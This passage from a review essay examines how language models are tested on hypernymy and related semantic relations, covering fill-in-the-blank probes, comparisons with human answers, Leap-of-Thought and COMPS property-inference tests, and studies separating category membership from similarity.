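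One remedy suits "kind of" questions particularly well. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, recommend contrast sets, in which two questions have the same options but different answers. Hyponymy supplies these almost for free:

*Trousers are a kind of:* (a) garment (b) jeans

*Which of these is a kind of trousers?* (a) garment (b) jeans

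A model that always picks the more general word, or always the more specific one, gets exactly one of the two questions in a pair right. It scores zero if a pair counts only when both answers are correct.

The other remedy is to remove the options and let the model answer freely. Chandak and colleagues did this, using a second model to decide whether each answer matched a reference. On a set of mathematics problems, the second model's judgements agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based check, while multiple-choice scores agreed poorly and were too high. WordNet could supply a list of acceptable answers, so that "clothing" would count as well as "garment". For answers not on the list, the second model would have to judge how two meanings are related, for example whether "legwear" is close enough, and if it had the same gaps as the model being tested, it could make the same mistakes.

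## Fill-in-the-blank tests of six relations, compared with human answers

A fill-in-the-blank test gives a model the start of a sentence, such as "a robin is a …", with no answers to choose from. The model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and the tester checks whether the most probable word, or one of the top five, has the tested relation to "robin". The format suits language models because it resembles their training. BERT learned to predict hidden words from the words on both sides, and most later models learned to predict the next word from the words before it.

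A fill-in-the-blank test gives no options, so a model can't succeed by picking the odd one out. But the sentence has to convey which relation the tester has in mind, and it may not. A model could reasonably continue "A robin is a" with "small", as in "A robin is a small brown creature", but a tester looking for "bird" would mark that wrong.

### BERT on robins and daisies

Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, tested two BERT models on 18 nouns from a 1983 psychology experiment. Each noun belongs to one of nine categories, such as bird, tool or flower. The smaller model ranked the right category first for 7 nouns (38.9%) and the larger one for 8 (44.4%). Both always ranked it in their top five. When a model didn't rank the category first, its first choice was always the noun itself, as in "a daisy is a daisy". That answer is true but uninformative, and it doesn't suggest that BERT failed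 to connect daisies with flowers.

Ettinger then inserted "not". In sentences like "a robin is a …", both models always gave the true word ("bird") a higher probability than the false one ("tree"). They also always gave "bird" the higher probability in sentences like "a robin is not a …", where it is the false word. The 1983 experiment had found something similar in an electrical brain response that reflects how expected a word was, about 0.4 seconds after a person reads it. This response also indicated that "bird" was the expected word after "not", although people given more time don't make the mistake.

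BERT did better with sentences that someone might say. For "most smokers find that quitting isn't very …", "easy" is true and "difficult" is false. In every negative sentence of this kind, the larger model gave the true word a higher probability than the false one. Ettinger attributes this to such sentences being more common in the training text. People also rarely say that a robin is not a tree, because they mostly deny things that somebody might have believed. A model trained to predict words could therefore give a related noun a high probability after "is not a", even if it has learned what "not" means.

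Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, extended the negation test from 18 sentence pairs to 750. They found BERT quite sensitive to negation and suggested that the original test's small size had skewed the earlier conclusion. *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) uses a context sentence that rules out a particular word for the blank. RoBERTa-large dropped the ruled-out word more than half the time, while a small BERT model hardly changed its answers. None of the four models came close to dropping the word every time.

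### More nouns, plurals and other prompts

In *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) kept Ettinger's nine categories but used 576 nouns from WordNet. BERT's first choice was the right category for only 23% of the nouns, and its top five included the right category for 49%. Because a noun has several correct hypernyms, they also scored BERT on which of the nine category names it gave the highest probability. By this measure, it got 67.5% right in the singular ("a robin is a …") but 44.1% in the plural ("robins are …"), where it classified cars as trees, for example. It got both forms right for only 36.6% of the nouns.

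Someone who knows that a car is a vehicle also knows that cars are vehicles, so Ravichander and colleagues concluded that BERT's knowledge was not systematic. BERT also did better, at 78%, on pairs that Wikipedia states in the form "X is a Y", perhaps because it had memorised sentences. But such pairs are probably more familiar in general, which could explain the result instead.

They also tried word2vec, an older model that represents each word by a fixed list of numbers, and chose the category whose numbers were most similar to the noun's. This scored 60.6% in the singular, only 7 points below BERT, and 54.7% in the plural, more than 10 points above BERT. The nine-way choice is undemanding because birds, tools and buildings have so little in common that association alone is often enough to pick the right category. Association also helped with the random distractors in the trousers question.

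Hanna and Mareček (2021), in *Analyzing BERT’s Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, asked whether the sentence was at fault. They tried several prompts on 863 common nouns from 25 categories, and here any word in BERT's vocabulary could be the answer:

| Prompt | Right category ranked first |
|---|---|
| An apple is a type of … | 16.2% |
| An apple is a … | 30.3% |
| My favorite … is an apple | 35.7% |
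| a …, such as an apple | 48.3% |
| An apple is a … So is a pear. | 51.7% |

The last prompt's score rises to 57.4% if repetitions of the noun don't count as answers. Naming a second member of the category also makes the noun less ambiguous. For example, "orange" could mean a fruit or a colour, but next to "purple" it can only mean a colour. The most explicit prompt, with "type of", did worst, perhaps because people rarely write such sentences.

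Even the better scores understate how often BERT was right. Hanna and Mareček checked 100 of the answers they had marked wrong for the "such as" prompt and judged 35 of them correct. For example, BERT had called embezzlement a felony when the answer key said "crime". Correcting for this raises the prompt's score from 48% to about 66%. The same check raised the "favorite" prompt's score from 36% to 76%.

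However, a good prompt can produce words that fit the grammar but are unrelated to the noun. On a harder set of 1,500 words, BERT's first answer to the "favorite" prompt was "word" for 305 of them. With the "such as" prompt, it often answered "few" for cities, presumably because of phrases like "a few, such as Minneapolis". Hanna and Mareček therefore did not claim that BERT understands hypernymy.

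### Six relations, with people doing the same task

These studies covered one relation and had no human scores for the same sentences. In 2025, researchers tested both models and people on six relations: hypernymy, hyponymy, holonymy, meronymy, antonymy and synonymy. They used 40 prompts and more than 10,000 sentences. The six models were the small and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, with 110 to 355 million parameters (numbers adjusted during training), and two versions of Llama-3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

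The nouns came from HyperLex and from a collection of category members that people had named in experiments. For each noun, the researchers used WordNet to list every acceptable answer, including hypernyms and hyponyms up to two hops away. They accepted words related to any sense of the noun, so "ending" has both "termination" and "conclusion" as synonyms. They removed pairs of words that were related in more than one way. They also tried each blank after both "a" and "an" and combined the results, because the article shows whether the answer starts with a vowel sound. In Ettinger's test, BERT had completed "a hammer is a …" with "tool" and "a hammer is an …" with "object".

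Forty-eight crowd workers completed the same sentences. Four workers saw each sentence and typed up to five nouns each. The researchers pooled these answers and ranked them by frequency so they could compare them with each model's ranked list.

### The five measures, worked through for "wall"

A correct completion of "a wall is a part of a …" is a holonym of "wall". The acceptable answers might be "building" and "house", and a model's list might begin *building, arch, partition, house*. The two middle answers have the wrong relation to "wall", because in WordNet an arch is a part of a wall and a wall is a kind of partition.

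**Soundness** is the share of prompts for which the first answer is acceptable. "Building" is acceptable, so the model scores 1 on this prompt.

**Completeness** is the share of acceptable answers that appear among the model's top *k* predictions, where *k* is normally the number of acceptable answers. Here *k* is 2 and the top two predictions are "building" and "arch", so the score is 1/2.

**Prototypicality** compares the model's list with the human one:

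P = ½ × (1 if both lists have the same first word, otherwise 0) + ½ × E

E = 1 − (edit distance) / 2*k*

Here *k* is the length of the human list. The edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one list into the other, with 1 for each word inserted or deleted and 2 for each word replaced. People answered *building, home, house, room*. Deleting "arch" and "partition" from the model's list and inserting "home" and "room" produces the human list, for a distance of 4. E is then 1 − 4/8 = 0.5, and P is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

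**Distinguishability** measures whether words in the right relation *r* come ahead of words in another relation *s*:

D(*r*, *s*) = max(δ(*r*, *s*) − δ(*r*, *r*), 0)

δ(*r*, *s*) is the average position of the *s*-words when the prompt asks for *r*, as a fraction of the list. The holonyms are in positions 1 and 4 out of 4, an average of 0.625. The part, "arch", is at 0.5, which is ahead of that average, so the model scores 0 for telling holonyms from parts. "Partition" is at 0.75, so it scores 0.125 for telling holonyms from hypernyms. With the order *building, house, arch, partition*, the two scores would be 0.375 and 0.625. (The researchers average the positions over all nouns and prompts before subtracting.)

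**Symmetry** applies only to antonyms and synonyms. It measures whether each word in a pair is among the top answers for the other. For example, "question" should bring up "answer", and vice versa. The main results use the top five answers.

### How far the models fell short

| Measure | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness, antonymy | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Soundness, other relations | 0.54 to 0.75 | mostly about 0.30 |
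| Completeness, other relations | 0.38 to 0.50 | below 0.25 |
| Symmetry, antonymy | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Symmetry, synonymy | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Distinguishability, total for 30 pairs of relations | 21.3 | 12.3 |

On most relations, the best model's soundness was less than half the human score. Prototypicality has no human score because it is measured against the human answers. The models reached about 0.4 for antonymy and stayed below 0.3 for hypernymy, holonymy and synonymy.

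Each distinguishability total is the sum of the 30 D scores. The larger Llama's total of 12.3 therefore means an average D of 0.41, compared with 0.71 for people and 0.25 for the smaller BERT. The researchers read the totals as the number of pairs that people or a model can tell apart, but 12.3 doesn't mean that Llama separated 12 pairs and failed on the other 18.

Llama did best on hypernymy, holonymy, antonymy and synonymy. RoBERTa-large did best on hyponymy and meronymy, with a soundness of about 0.25, even though the smaller Llama is more than 20 times its size. The researchers compare this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" can't answer when the question starts from B. They conclude that learning from the text on both sides of a word helps with these two relations.

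The difference may simply come from how the models are tested. RoBERTa fills exactly one blank at the end of the sentence, whereas Llama predicts whatever comes next, which after "a wall has a" could easily be an adjective. The researchers acknowledge that a fixed number of blanks may be a hint. That hint would matter most for open-ended prompts like this one.

### Why opposites are the exception

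The researchers suggest that models do well on antonyms because opposites often occur together, in phrases like "day or night". Antonyms also leave less room for disagreement. A noun had 1.1 acceptable antonyms on average, compared with 20.5 hyponyms. In 6% of the antonymy sentences, everyone gave the same single word.

But the models also produced opposites on prompts for other relations. For "an answer is similar to a …", people gave "response", "reply" and "solution", while five of the six models ranked "question" first. The BERT and RoBERTa models confused every other relation with antonymy more than with anything else. A model that tends to produce opposites regardless of the prompt will score well on antonymy, so some of the success on antonymy comes from the same tendency as the errors on synonymy.

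The Llama models showed this tendency less strongly. They mainly confused hyponyms with hypernyms and synonyms. People also confused these three relations to some extent, understandably, since "home" is close to being a hyponym, hypernym and synonym of "house". Antonymy is still the easiest relation for recent models when the task is to name the relation between two definitions. In *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (2026), models given no worked examples got 50% of antonym pairs right in both orders, compared with 22% for hypernymy and 3% for holonymy.

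### What a low score leaves open

The soundness scores above are averages over all the prompts for a relation, and some of those prompts are strange. Hardly anyone would write that a wall "belongs to constituents of" a building. Others don't specify the relation. It is impossible to be both a dog and a cat, but "cat" is not an antonym of "dog". The researchers also list the prompt on which each model did best, and these scores are much higher:

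| Relation | Best soundness on a single prompt | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 0.86 | Llama-8B |
| Synonymy | 0.65 | Llama-70B |
| Hypernymy | 0.47 | RoBERTa-large |
| Holonymy | 0.45 | Llama-70B |
| Hyponymy | 0.39 | RoBERTa-large |
| Meronymy | 0.33 | RoBERTa-large |

With the right wording, Llama came close to the human average for antonyms and fell within the human range for synonyms. This comparison favors the models because it uses their best prompt, chosen after the fact, but average human scores. Still, a model that finds 86% of antonyms with one wording has not failed to learn them, regardless of how it scores with the other eight. For hyponymy and meronymy, no prompt brought any model near the human range.

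People had other advantages. They were told to type nouns, and each completed several hundred sentences, enough to work out what kind of answer was expected. The models were given each sentence with no instructions or earlier examples, and could answer with any word. One of the larger Llama's top three answers to "an answer is similar to a …" was "but", which might continue the sentence but wouldn't answer a question about synonyms. The human scores also come from four people's pooled answers, so one person's odd answer rarely ranks first, and an individual would probably have scored lower.

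The researchers used only single words in the vocabularies of all six models, which limited what they could test. The answer key is also incomplete. For six of the seven prompts, people and all six models named "university" as the whole to which a professor belongs, but this was counted as wrong because WordNet doesn't list it. Such cases were too rare to explain the gap between people and models.

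The researchers accepted every sense of an ambiguous word, which removes another unfair penalty. In Hanna and Mareček's main measure, "orange" has only one correct answer at a time, so a model can't get full marks for it. Mircea and Cheung (2023), in *BALAUR*, also kept ambiguous words and allowed several answers in a set of more than 9,000 prompts. Their prompts begin "In the context of hypernymy", which identifies the relation being tested, provided the model has learned the term.

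A low score need not mean that a model lacks the knowledge, and the best evidence for this comes from testing the same model in two formats. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, fill-in prompts like "a poodle is a kind of" and yes-or-no questions like "is it true that a poodle is a mammal?" In the yes-or-no format, a correct pair received a stronger "yes" than an incorrect pair 97% of the time. In the fill-in format, the average of 1/rank for the correct words was only 0.19, where 1 would mean that they always came first. The model recognised hypernyms far more reliably than it produced the ones on the answer key.

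The opposite mismatch also occurred when "fruit" was the model's most likely word after "olives are a kind of", but the model answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit. So a fill-in-the-blank test can credit a model with an answer that it contradicts when asked directly.

Rodriguez and colleagues also trained the model on correct pairs in both formats. The average of 1/rank rose from 0.19 to 0.73 for correct words, but also from 0.02 to 0.11 for incorrect ones. Training seems to have made category words more likely in general, not only where they were correct. This resembles the shortcut in older hypernymy classifiers, which learned to recognise a typical category word without using the other word in the pair.

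Model size had less effect in the six-relation comparison than one might expect. The large versions of BERT and RoBERTa beat the small ones on average soundness by 0.04 to 0.09, but the larger Llama beat the smaller one by only 0.01, despite having nearly nine times as many parameters. The smaller Llama was generally better on hypernymy and antonymy. The larger one has probably learned at least as many opposites, but as a better text predictor it likely assigns probability to more ways of continuing a sentence besides the one-word answer the tester wants. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) also notes that large models diverge from the words people produce in such tasks.

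### Typical answers in newer models

All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer evidence comes from slightly different tasks. It bears most directly on prototypicality, where the 2025 comparison has a weakness of its own. To check whether people share a typical answer, the researchers computed the normalised entropy of the pooled responses:

R = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* / log₂ *n*

Here *p* is each word's share of the responses and *n* is the number of different words. R is set to 0 if everyone gives the same word, and is 1 if all the words are equally common. R averaged 0.83 for antonymy but above 0.95 for hyponymy and meronymy. The researchers concluded that those two relations have hardly any typical answers and left them out of the prototypicality scores.

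However, each person could give five words, and the formula ignores their order. If four people all answered "rose, tulip, daisy, lily, violet" when asked for flowers, each word would have an equal share and R would be 1. That value would indicate no typical answer, even though the four people agreed completely and may all have thought of a rose first.

Newer models evidently find the typical member of a category but lack the human spread of answers around it. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of a category and compared their answers in 20 categories with the first answers of American students from around 2004. For trees, 31% of the students said "oak", so people do have a typical answer for at least some categories, but 95% of the models said it. The models also rarely gave people's second choices. "Orange" was the first fruit named by 14% of students but made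 up only 3 of 828 model answers.

Models' answers also vary less than people's in free association, where people say whatever word comes to mind. In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), 100 people averaged 38.4 on a measure of variety, while three models averaged 14.5, 6.8 and 1.4 at an ordinary randomness setting. The models with less varied answers tended to give more typical human answers. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) found that models were less likely to identify the typical member of an Italian category if people had named many members of it.

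Analogies avoid the problem of wording because they convey a relation by example. In "farmer is to tractor as painter is to …", the first pair shows that the answer should be a tool. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5-mini, on 588 analogies covering 20 relations. The match between the models' answers and people's varied by relation. The models produced 5,943 different completions in about 203,000 responses, while people produced 9,136 in about 26,000. Part of that difference comes from asking the same six models repeatedly. Completeness and prototypicality partly reward a model for reproducing the whole range of human answers, so a model with predictable answers can score low on them even when its first answer is right.

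## Leap-of-Thought and COMPS: inferring properties from unstated category membership

A model can complete "a robin is a …" with "bird" without using the category to infer anything about robins. People use categories mainly to draw conclusions. Someone who knows that whales are mammals and learns that mammals have belly buttons can work out that whales have them. Psychologists call this property inheritance, because the members of a category inherit its properties. The question about the museum and the trousers relied on this kind of inference.

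### How a Leap-of-Thought item works

Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues (2020) built a test of this kind in *Leap-Of-Thought*. They wanted users to be able to correct a model's mistake by typing one general sentence, without retraining the model. This works only if the model can connect the new sentence with what it has already learned.

Each item contains several statements and a claim that the model has to judge true or false. A program assembles the items from WordNet and ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. It starts with a link, such as "a whale is a mammal", and looks up a property of the category, such as "a mammal has a belly button". From these it derives the claim "a whale has a belly button". It then adds four distractors to the prompt. These are statements, whereas the distractors in WordNetQA are wrong answer options.

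| Statement | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant link | A whale is a mammal | Connects the whale to the property |
| Relevant property | A mammal has a belly button | Supplies the new information |
| Distractor property | A fish does not have a belly button | Gives the opposite answer for another category |
| Distractor link | A whale is not a fish | Shows that the other category doesn't apply |
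| Distractor subject | Some other fact about whales | Repeats "whale" without helping |
| Distractor predicate | Some other fact about belly buttons | Repeats "belly button" without helping |

The distractor property matters most because, if the prompt contained only one sentence about belly buttons, a model could copy its answer from that sentence without using any information about whales. With one sentence for mammals and another for fish, the model has to identify which one applies to whales.

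The program generates false claims from the same material by reversing the roles. It takes the distractor property, finds a member of the category it describes, such as salmon, and derives that "a salmon has a belly button" is false. The sentence about mammals is now the distractor. Half of the claims are true.

Talmor and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 30,906 of these items and tested it on 1,289 others. To guard against lexical memorisation, they gave the test items different subjects and objects from the training items. They also removed both links from half of the training items. When they skipped this step, the model learned to answer "false" whenever a link was missing.

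### With and without the link

The table shows the percentage of correct answers in three conditions. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model and test | Claim only | Link stated | Link left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, "kind of" | 65.2 | 99.7 | 88.8 |
| RoBERTa, "part of" (no training on this relation) | 70.8 | 99.4 | 86.9 |
| RoBERTa, trained on two other tasks, "kind of" | 65.4 | 98.4 | 79.1 |
| ESIM, "kind of" | 61.3 | 79.8 | 76.1 |

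RoBERTa could already judge some claims correctly with no other information. When the prompt stated both the link and the property, RoBERTa made almost no mistakes. In the last condition, the prompt stated that mammals have belly buttons and fish don't, but not whether a whale is a mammal or a fish. RoBERTa got 88.8% right, nearly 24 points more than with the claim alone, so it must have supplied something like the missing link.

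The "part of" items use a different rule: if a hand has cells and cells have atoms, then a hand has atoms. RoBERTa was not trained on any such items, yet it scored 86.9% with the links left out. It could already judge 70.8% of the claims correctly without any statements, so the statements added only 16 points, compared with 24 for the "kind of" items.

The third row is some evidence that the main model's result does not come only from learning the tricks of the format from 30,906 training items. Talmor and colleagues trained that version on yes-or-no questions about general knowledge and, separately, on puzzles in which the prompt states every necessary fact. Neither task requires a model to combine a stated rule with a fact it already knows, but adding the statements still raised the score from 65.4% to 79.1%. When the researchers replaced the subject of each claim with a nonsense word such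 as "foltopia", the main model scored 55.6%, so it could get few of the answers from the statements alone.

ESIM, the older network from the WordNetQA study, scored 76.1% with the links left out. Stating the links raised its score by less than 4 points, so it can't have been using them much. It probably compared the animal in the claim with the two categories and chose the more similar one. A salmon resembles a fish more than it resembles a mammal, and a model can exploit that without having learned that a salmon is a kind of fish.

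### Reasoning from false beliefs

To find out why RoBERTa failed on the remaining items, Talmor and colleagues checked its "beliefs" about each missing link, meaning its answers when asked about the link directly, such as whether a whale is a mammal and whether a whale is a fish. They then sorted the items by whether these answers were correct.

They did the same with a second set of items about invented properties. In one, the model has to decide whether a toucan belongs to "group-1". The prompt includes the rules that anything with wings belongs to group-1 and anything with a carapace (a shell-like part) doesn't, but it doesn't list a toucan's parts.

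| Beliefs about the missing facts | Real properties | Invented properties |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 99.7% | 95.0% |
| Some wrong | 70.0% | 66.3% |
| All wrong | 13.0% | 7.1% |
| Overall | 88.8% | 76.9% |
| Overall, after correcting wrong beliefs in the prompt | 98.3% | 94.1% |

The 13.0% is as informative as the 99.7%, because a model that was merely confused when its beliefs were wrong would score about 50%. RoBERTa's much lower score is what we would expect if it reasoned properly from false premises. For example, if a whale were a fish, RoBERTa would be right to conclude that a whale has no belly button. Adding the correct links to the prompt for the 17% of beliefs that were wrong raised the overall score to 98.3%.

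However, the 13.0% comes from very few items. If each item depends on two beliefs, the percentages in the table imply that both were correct for about 69% of the items, one was wrong for 28%, and both were wrong for about 3% (around 40 items). But the invented properties show the same pattern, so it is unlikely to be an accident.

The invented properties also rule out the explanation that RoBERTa was guessing from what it had already learned about the property. It might have been able to guess whether an animal has a belly button without the statements, and it might have guessed better for animals it had learned more about. It could not have learned anything about group-1 beforehand, and it scored close to 50% when given only the claim. Its success on these items must come from combining the rule with something it had learned about toucans.

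They do not rule out similarity as the explanation. Suppose a model bases every answer on how closely two words are associated, and it associates "whale" more with "fish" than with "mammal". It would then classify a whale as a fish and, for the same reason, apply the sentence about fish and answer that whales do not have belly buttons. Its answers about categories and properties would match perfectly, even though neither relied on a category link.

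Supplying missing information does not always help as much as it did in Leap-of-Thought. *Inferring Implicit Relations in Complex Questions with Language Models* (Katz, Geva and Berant, 2022) studied questions such as "Does Santa Claus work during summer?", whose answer depends on the date of a holiday it doesn't mention. The largest GPT-3 model identified between 53% and 59% of the relations that people considered necessary, but telling it the right relations did not improve its answers. The difference may be that Talmor and colleagues supplied the missing fact itself, while Katz and colleagues supplied only the kind of fact to look for. GPT-3 still had to recall the date and draw the conclusion.

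### COMPS: robins, penguins and wugs

Unlike Leap-of-Thought, which states the property and leaves out the category, *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) states the category of an invented creature and requires the model to supply the property from its own knowledge. Given that a wug is a robin, for example, the model should infer that a wug can fly.

Each item is a pair of sentences that differ in one word. Misra and colleagues measure the probability the model assigns to the phrase "can fly" after each version of the preceding text, rather than asking it a question. A pair counts as correct if the phrase is more probable in the true version, so random guessing would again score 50%. The scores in the table are averages for 22 models from 2019 to 2021 on items about animals.

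| Version | Text (true / false) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Base | A robin / penguin can fly. | 67.1% |
| One nonsense word | A wug is a robin / penguin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | 68.9% |
| Distractor first | A dax is a penguin. A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug / dax can fly. | 59.2% |
| Distractor in between | A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin. Therefore, a wug / dax can fly. | 47.2% |

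The properties come from a study in which 123 people listed properties of everyday things. Such lists have large gaps because people mention what is distinctive and skip what is obvious. Participants listed "can breathe" for only 6 of 152 animals, so an answer key based on the raw lists would have marked a model wrong for answering that the other 146 breathe. Researchers had filled in the gaps by hand in an extended version, which covers 521 concepts and 3,645 properties.

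The choice of the false concept determines how hard a pair is. For each true concept, Misra and colleagues looked for the most similar concept that lacks the property, using three different measures of similarity, and added a fourth concept at random. For "has striped patterns" and "zebra", they obtained these:

| Source | What counts as similar | False concept |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | A shared hypernym far down in the hierarchy | horse |
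| Property lists | A large share of properties in common | deer |
| Co-occurrence | Similar surroundings in text | giraffe |
| Random choice | – | bat |

The WordNet measure, which Wu and Palmer introduced in 1994, depends on depth, meaning the distance from the top of the hierarchy:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = 2 × depth of the lowest shared hypernym / (depth of *a* + depth of *b*)

Zebra and horse score 0.88 out of 1. Concepts that share only a hypernym near the top of the hierarchy, such as zebra and table, score much lower.

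This produced 49,280 base pairs, of which nearly 13,900 are about animals. As with WordNetQA, models did far better with random alternatives. The worst model scored 71% on those, while the best score on any of the similar alternatives was 76%. GPT-J, the best model overall, chose correctly against all four alternatives for 53% of the combinations of concept and property, well above the 6.25% expected from guessing. For the other 47%, it chose at least one animal or object without the property.

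### What the distractor removes

With one nonsense word, the models scored slightly higher than on the base pairs, even though their training data never included the fact that wugs fly. This could reflect inheritance, but word association could also explain it. The test text contains both "robin" and "fly", and a model that associates those two words will assign "can fly" a higher probability after "robin" than after "penguin", regardless of how it represents "wug".

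The distractor removes this advantage. Both versions of a pair now mention the robin and the penguin in the same order and differ only in the final nonsense word. Any association between "robin" and "fly" is present in both, so only a model that keeps track of which nonsense word refers to which bird can tell the versions apart. Most of the models' success disappeared, with an average score across the two distractor positions of 53.2%, barely above chance.

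GPT-J's treatment of hooves is a good illustration. Higher (less negative) numbers mean that the model finds "has hooves" more probable:

| Text before "has hooves" | True version | False version |
|---|---|---|
| A horse / dog | −3.83 | −4.96 |
| A fep is a horse / dog. Therefore, a fep | −2.15 | −3.39 |
| A fep is a horse. A wug is a dog. Therefore, a fep / wug | −3.62 | −3.09 |

GPT-J evidently encodes the fact that horses have hooves, and it seems to extend this property to the fep. When the text mentions a dog in between, the model attributes the hooves to the dog instead.

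The distractor's position had a large effect on models that read from left to right, especially the larger ones. When the distractor came in between, GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored 26 points below chance on items whose base version it had got right. On a smaller set of items, the largest version of GPT-3 scored about 91% with one nonsense word, but well below chance with the distractor in between. Two GPT-3.5 models, which OpenAI had also trained on code and on human feedback, had the same problem. Scores below chance mean that these models systematically credited the property to the creature mentioned last.

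The models' errors also suggest that the high scores do not come entirely from inheritance. When a model got a base pair wrong, for example by assigning a higher probability to penguins flying, it still got the version with one nonsense word right 41% of the time. A consistent reasoner with the same false belief would get both wrong. Some of these inconsistencies may arise because a bare sentence such as "A robin can fly" is odd and may not bring out everything a model has learned, but they are too frequent to ignore.

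The particular nonsense words do not explain the models' errors. "Wug" appears online as the name of a bird-like creature from a famous experiment with children, so Misra and colleagues repeated the test with random words such as "kifosa". The models preferred the same version as before in 80% of the pairs. A larger gap is that nobody tested people on the same items. Most readers would surely tell the wug from the dax, but it is unknown how often they would confuse the two over hundreds of such pairs.

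### Worked examples and position

All of these models received the sentences with no indication of the task. In *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024) therefore put up to six worked examples in the prompt, with and without instructions. They tested 12 models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, including versions of Llama-3 and Gemma-2.

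In one set of examples, the creature with the property always came first, and in the other it always came second. This design deliberately let the models learn either to infer which creature inherits the property from its animal category or just to pick a position. At test time, the correct creature was in the same position as in the examples for half of the items and in the other position for the rest.

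With the original sentences, most models learned the task from the examples. Their accuracy started at chance and rose with more examples to roughly the level of their base knowledge, so they had failed earlier at least partly because they didn't recognize the task. But when the researchers rephrased the items as questions ("Which one of them has a flat tail?"), many models picked the position where the answer had appeared in the examples, and some scored below chance when the answer was elsewhere. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B showed some of this tendency but stayed well above chance.

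It is hard to call this a pure reasoning error, because the six examples fit the position rule as well as the intended one, and a person in a hurry might choose the simpler rule too. That explanation does not apply to the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B, which favoured the first creature even after six examples in which the answer was always the second. Otherwise, instruction-tuned models were more robust than those without such training, and all four of them scored above chance on both versions.

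COMPS remains in use for small models. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists it among the official tests of the 2026 BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on roughly as much language as a child hears. Bylinina (2026), in *Augustinian BabyLM*, used it to test whether images help a model learn. Before training a model on about 10 million words of text, she replaced the random starting values of many words with values derived from images of the things they name. This raised the score by 1.4 points on the base pairs and 3.7 points on those with one nonsense word. It barely changed the score on the pairs with a distractor, where the model must remember which of two invented things belongs to which category. The distractor pairs thus seem to measure a separate skill, and a low score on them does not show that a model lacks knowledge of categories.

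### Inference or similarity?

Simple word matching can't explain all of these results, because RoBERTa handled invented properties and later models learned to cope with the distractor. Similarity is harder to rule out as an explanation. A model might extend a property from birds to robins because robins resemble birds, in which case it would also extend the property to bats.

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, separated the two. They asked four models questions like this:

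*Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?*

"Daxable" means nothing, so the answer can depend only on how dogs and corgis are related. In half of the 4,032 pairs, the second thing belonged to the category. In the other half it did not, and half of those pairs were chosen so that the second thing was as similar to the category as possible. By one measure of similarity, a headlight is closer to "vehicle" (0.82) than a hot-air balloon is (0.59), although only the balloon is a vehicle. By another, based on people's choices of the odd one out among three things, a bee is closer to "bird" (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82).

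The models gave the answer implied by category membership in 79% to 90% of the pairs, where guessing gives 50%. On average they favoured "yes" for members of a category, including dissimilar ones, and "no" for non-members, except that Llama-3-8B favoured "yes" for similar non-members. When the premise and the question named different properties, the models answered "no" at least 83% of the time, so they were not just matching "daxable" in one with "daxable" in the other.

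But the models also leaned more strongly towards "yes" the more similar the two things were, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.68 for the measure based on people's choices. Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of each model's internal state that carries the judgement "a corgi is a kind of dog". When they copied this part from the processing of one question into that of another, the answer changed accordingly in 80% to 85% of a balanced set of cases. When similarity and category membership conflicted, the figure fell to between 63% and 67%. With the other measure of similarity, the drop was only 3 to 5 percentage points.

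So these models do use category membership, but they don't keep it separate from resemblance. That is not necessarily a defect. In a 1998 experiment, people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, even though they agreed that both are birds. We don't know whether people would also extend the property to bats, because the experiment didn't test animals outside the category.

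Models can even learn categories that nobody has named. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented eight entities and arranged them in a hierarchy in which entities in the same group shared more invented properties. They mixed sentences about these entities into the ordinary training text of models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. One further property appeared with only one entity, yet the models came to assign it a higher probability for that entity's closest relative than they assigned, for that relative, to properties of more distant entities. Since every word was made up, the models can't have learned this from earlier text, and the effect vanished when the researchers removed the shared properties.

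In this experiment, only shared properties define the groups, so belonging to a group is the same as resembling its members. The experiment therefore does not decide between the two explanations, but it shows how a tendency to generalise along categories could arise from predicting words. The effect was weaker in larger models trained on the same data. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise individual facts so quickly that categories help them less. Models generalised better when they had more ordinary training before the invented entities were introduced.

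### Knowing a category and using it

Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, separated knowledge of a category from its use in a different way. They compared seven text-only models, including versions of Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, with models derived from them by further training on images and text. Training on pictures of dogs might improve a model's knowledge of what kind of thing a dog is.

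Their main test, TaxonomiGQA, contains no pictures. It describes a scene in words and asks about it:

*There is a dog on a yellow surfing board. […] In the scene, are there any mammals?*

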